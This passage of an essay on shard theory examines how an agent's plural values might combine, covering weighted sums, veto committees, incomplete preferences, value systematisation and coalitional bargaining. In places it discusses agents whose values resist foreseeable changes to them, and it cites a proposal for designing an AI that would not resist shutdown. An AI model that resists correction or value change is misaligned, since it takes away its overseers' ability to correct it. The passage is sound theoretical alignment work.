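Where the result applies, it shows that the agent's behaviour fits one function. This is more informative than the fact that some function fits any behaviour, because this function is built from the agent's original values. The agreement in effect turns strong plurality into weak plurality, but the agent can still care about each charity for its own sake, much as a couple with a joint budget can still want different things.

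The result also doesn't justify any particular weights. Suppose the agent's satisfaction with each charity's share grows with the square root of the money. Equal weights then give each charity $500, while weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give research $800 and the shelter $200. Both policies are Pareto optimal. If satisfaction is instead proportional to the money, equal weights make the agent indifferent between all divisions, and any other weights give everything to one charity. The agent may have settled on an even split, but in this case no weighted sum explains why it prefers that split to every other division.

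The weights have to come from something like bargaining, and the context in which the agent bargains could affect the outcome. If the agent makes its plan at work, the value that is active at home will have little influence on the plan. A smoker who sits down after breakfast to plan the week, with no craving, may plan to buy no cigarettes. Reflection also happens in a particular context, so a context-bound value that is inactive there could lose most of its influence without the agent properly weighing it.

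Lee and colleagues model subagents as probability distributions and find a further obstacle. For some groups, no positive weights make every member better off than it would be alone. Such a group could still compromise, but at least one member would have no incentive to join.

Fixed weights also assume that all the values are judged by the same beliefs. Critch shows that when the parties' beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and give more priority over time to whoever predicts events better. If two parties start with equal weights, and one gave today's news a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, the weights become 3/4 and 1/4. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes the policy as optimal for a single decision problem, in which a weighted coin decides at the start which party's picture of the world is true. Such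 an agent would trade off its values at changing rates, but according to a plan made in advance. Shards, however, are supposed to share one world model, so there would be no reason for their weights to change in this way.

### Values with vetoes

The donation agent loses money because whichever value is active determines its choice. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that avoids the loss by leaving some options unranked. The agent prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but whichever of the two it has, it won't swap it for the other. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would swap freely in both directions.

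Wentworth models the agent as a committee whose members must all approve any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each vetoes any swap that would take away its topping. These vetoes prevent anyone from draining the committee's money through a cycle of trades. If the two values in the donation example had vetoes, they would block every switch and the agent would pay no fees. But shard theory's bidding has no vetoes, because the plan with the most support wins.

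Economists had considered similar agents. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes the *inertia* condition from Truman Bewley's work, under which a person with a default option gives it up only for something they prefer. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Bewley, Robert Aumann and others have argued that a rational person need not be able to rank every pair of options. People can fail to compare options because the options are unclear or because working out the answer would take too long.

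Wentworth shows that a committee can represent any preferences that don't run in circles. As with utility functions, finding such a committee doesn't prove that the agent has parts matching its members. For example, someone might keep a mushroom pizza just because they have never tried pepperoni.

In June 2023, Wentworth partly withdrew the argument. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, credits Nate Soares with persuading him that an agent with unranked options can do better, by its own standards, if it completes its ranking. In the new example, the two authors share a pizza and have these utilities:

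| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both want to get from mushroom to pepperoni, but their vetoes block the route through anchovy. So they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

Suppose, for example, that they are equally likely to start with each pizza and get one offer of a random topping. With vetoes, they end up with mushroom 2/9 of the time, pepperoni 4/9 and anchovy 3/9. With the contract, the figures are 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9. The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves 1/9 from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer to mushroom.

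If they were three times as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David would lose anchovy more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by adding a lottery when the contract is signed. It gives David only a one-in-three chance of having to give up his veto, which again keeps the expected amount of anchovy the same. They conclude that an agent with unranked options of this sort has an incentive to complete its ranking, and will then act as a utility maximiser unless bargaining fails.

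### Whether the ranking has to be completed

The reply works for David and John, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it relies on a strange combination of foresight and short-sightedness. Each committee member looks far enough ahead to sign a contract, but refuses any swap that makes things immediately worse when there is no contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training might plan on behalf of short-sighted members. That is possible, but training responds to reward, not to how well an agent's values are satisfied. If the donation agent's reward didn't depend on the fees, training would not push it to stop paying them.

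Differing beliefs can also prevent agreement. If John expects many offers of anchovy and David expects few, they may not find odds that suit them both, although Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance might help. The contract might also have to change as new information arrives, and the members would then be agreeing on a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes the conclusion itself. Petersen gives a rule under which an agent that plans ahead may follow any plan it currently finds acceptable, unless another currently acceptable plan was clearly better at an earlier point. The exchange mattered in practice because Elliott Thornley had proposed using unranked options to design an AI that wouldn't resist being shut down.

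For example, an agent might prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either one. It could then swap pepperoni for anchovy and anchovy for mushroom, ending up with something worse than it started with. Under Petersen's rule, it can still make the first swap but turns down the mushroom, because it could have kept the pepperoni. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule avoid such losses in a wide range of decisions, including many under uncertainty, without ranking every option.

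In the pizza game, a planner like this would reject the policy of vetoing both swaps, because it gives David and John less than the contract does. The planner would accept both swaps, and its behaviour in this game would fit the ranking pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that a habit of vetoing can be wasteful, but an agent can avoid the waste by choosing a better plan for the game it is playing, without having to adopt that ranking for every other game.

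Petersen argues that an agent can choose a plan without completing its ranking of the options, and compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, anybody can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. For agents that don't know which choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that some sets of options always stay unranked, however many choices the agent faces.

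Much depends on how far ahead an agent plans. If it chose one Pareto optimal policy for its whole life, and could mix policies, Critch's result would apply and its behaviour would fit a single weighted sum. An agent that meets options it didn't foresee has to keep settling conflicts as they come up, and it may not use the same weights each time. Petersen's result shows what is possible, but it doesn't show whether training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

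### Narrow values absorbed by broader ones

In the arguments so far, each value keeps its content and only its influence changes. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process that could remove some values. An agent *systematises* its values when it learns to treat them as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo compares this to the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

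Suppose a woman values honesty for its own sake and also cares about other people's welfare. A lie would do 6 units of good now and 2 units of harm later through lost trust. If she counts dishonesty itself as a loss of 10, she tells the truth. If she then becomes a utilitarian and decides that honesty only ever mattered because it helps people, she no longer counts that loss, so the lie does 4 units of net good and she tells it. A weighted sum of the two values would have kept honesty as a separate term. Systematisation makes it only a means to welfare, which leaves her with one fewer ultimate motive.

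She might still tell the truth in nearly every case, so an observer could easily miss the change. As with the robot whose battery never runs down, the test is a case where honesty is no longer useful as a means. If she could tell a helpful lie that nobody would ever discover, only the systematised version of her would tell it.

According to Ngo, systematisation trades off simplicity against *conservatism*, which means keeping the values one already has. Utilitarianism is very simple, but accepting it means giving up many moral intuitions, so it mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. Many others have extended their concern from those around them to a much larger group without giving up so much. People rarely feel a need to systematise their tastes in food. Ngo expects early AIs with human-level general abilities to be more conservative than people, because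 artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so have less need to simplify.

A network's values could instead become narrower. If an AI values acquiring resources in general, but later training only lets it acquire money, valuing money would earn just as much reward and might be simpler to represent, so the broad value could disappear. Ngo calls this *value concretisation*. Narrowing doesn't necessarily preserve plurality, though. If an agent has merged all but one of its values into a single broad one, dropping the remaining value may simplify the agent further.

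A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. W might be a useful shortcut for planning, but the agent would still check whether the plans were good for X, Y and Z. Somebody who loves Alice and Bob may work to improve the economy for their sake and still care about the economy only as a means. On this view, people who end up loving the abstraction have lost track of why they adopted it.

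Ngo replies that the narrow values are often too vague to be left as they are. The rules "don't lie" and "don't hurt people" don't determine what to do when they conflict, and "don't lie" doesn't define what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle both questions. These problems give an agent good reason to revise its rules, but it could do so by adding exceptions instead of adopting a broader value. Another commenter pointed out that chess players improve partly by learning ever finer exceptions to their early principles, such as how much each piece is worth. An agent that handled moral conflicts this way would end up with more complicated values, not fewer. A further commenter noted that chess has a single aim behind all the exceptions. A person's values may have no such aim behind them.

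Some people who accept most of shard theory instead claim that human shards all serve one underlying function. From cases like the reader who gave up meat after a single argument, they infer that people have a general planner that aims to satisfy the weighted preferences of all the shards. Ngo thinks a broad value can replace the narrow ones, but this planner has no aim apart from them. This view is therefore monist in about as weak a sense as de Font-Reaulx's, since someone who aims to "satisfy all my values" still cares about as many things as they have values. The shards may not even define a single function. If a man flinches at spiders, his shards alone don't determine whether he should treat the flinch as a dislike of spiders and avoid them, or as a nuisance to train away.

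### Values that protect themselves, and coalitions

Shard theorists can answer Ngo with the argument they use about heroin, that an agent's existing values lead it to resist changes it can foresee. If the honest woman predicts that studying utilitarianism will turn her into someone who lies, her honesty gives her a reason not to study it. We would therefore expect an agent to resist, from the start, broad values that would erase its narrow ones.

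The resistance only works if she sees the change coming and can do something about it. Someone reading one persuasive book after another may not notice how their views are changing, and a network has little control over what training does to its weights. Shard theorists also expect a fair amount of merging between values. An agent that values both seeing diamonds and owning them might stop to look at one nearby and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more. Collecting the hundred first and then coming back would satisfy both values better, so the agent has reason under both to follow a single plan in such situations. Following that plan removes the wasteful dependence on context, but the agent still has two values.

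Ngo has since given more weight to resistance. *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another and with a drive to systematise. In its example, a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven concludes that heaven doesn't exist. Keeping the goal unchanged would mean acting on elaborate hypotheticals about a world in which heaven is real. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, for instance into a wish to avoid torture in this life. So neither pure conservatism nor pure simplicity is plausible, and Ngo expects the outcome to depend heavily on which goals came first, since an early goal can secure lasting influence before cleverer ones develop.

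The proposal makes three assumptions. Goals must be aware enough of their situation to look after their own interests. Bargaining between them must affect how they change, even though training may alter a network without its consent. Outside incentives must not dominate, though they can strengthen one goal's position against another. Ngo admits that the proposal is speculative, and finds the first assumption less plausible for simple subagents than for something like a whole worldview. This limits the proposal's use to shard theory, because an ordinary shard has no planner of its own. Lee and colleagues also point out that joining a coalition may not benefit all of a subagent's own parts.

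Coalitions also need their agreements to last, and nobody outside the agent enforces them. Ngo suggests that an agent might reason that if it breaks its past self's commitments, it can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. The donation example suggests that the terms matter too. Suppose the agent tosses its coin and research wins. At home, where it cares about the shelter, the agent has a strong incentive to break the agreement, because keeping it leaves the shelter with nothing, while going back to daily switching would give the shelter about $375. If the agent had split the money instead, the shelter would get $500, and going back to switching would cost it $125. If each value grows in proportion to the money, the coin toss and the split score the same on an equally weighted sum, but only the split gives the agent a reason to keep the agreement in both places.
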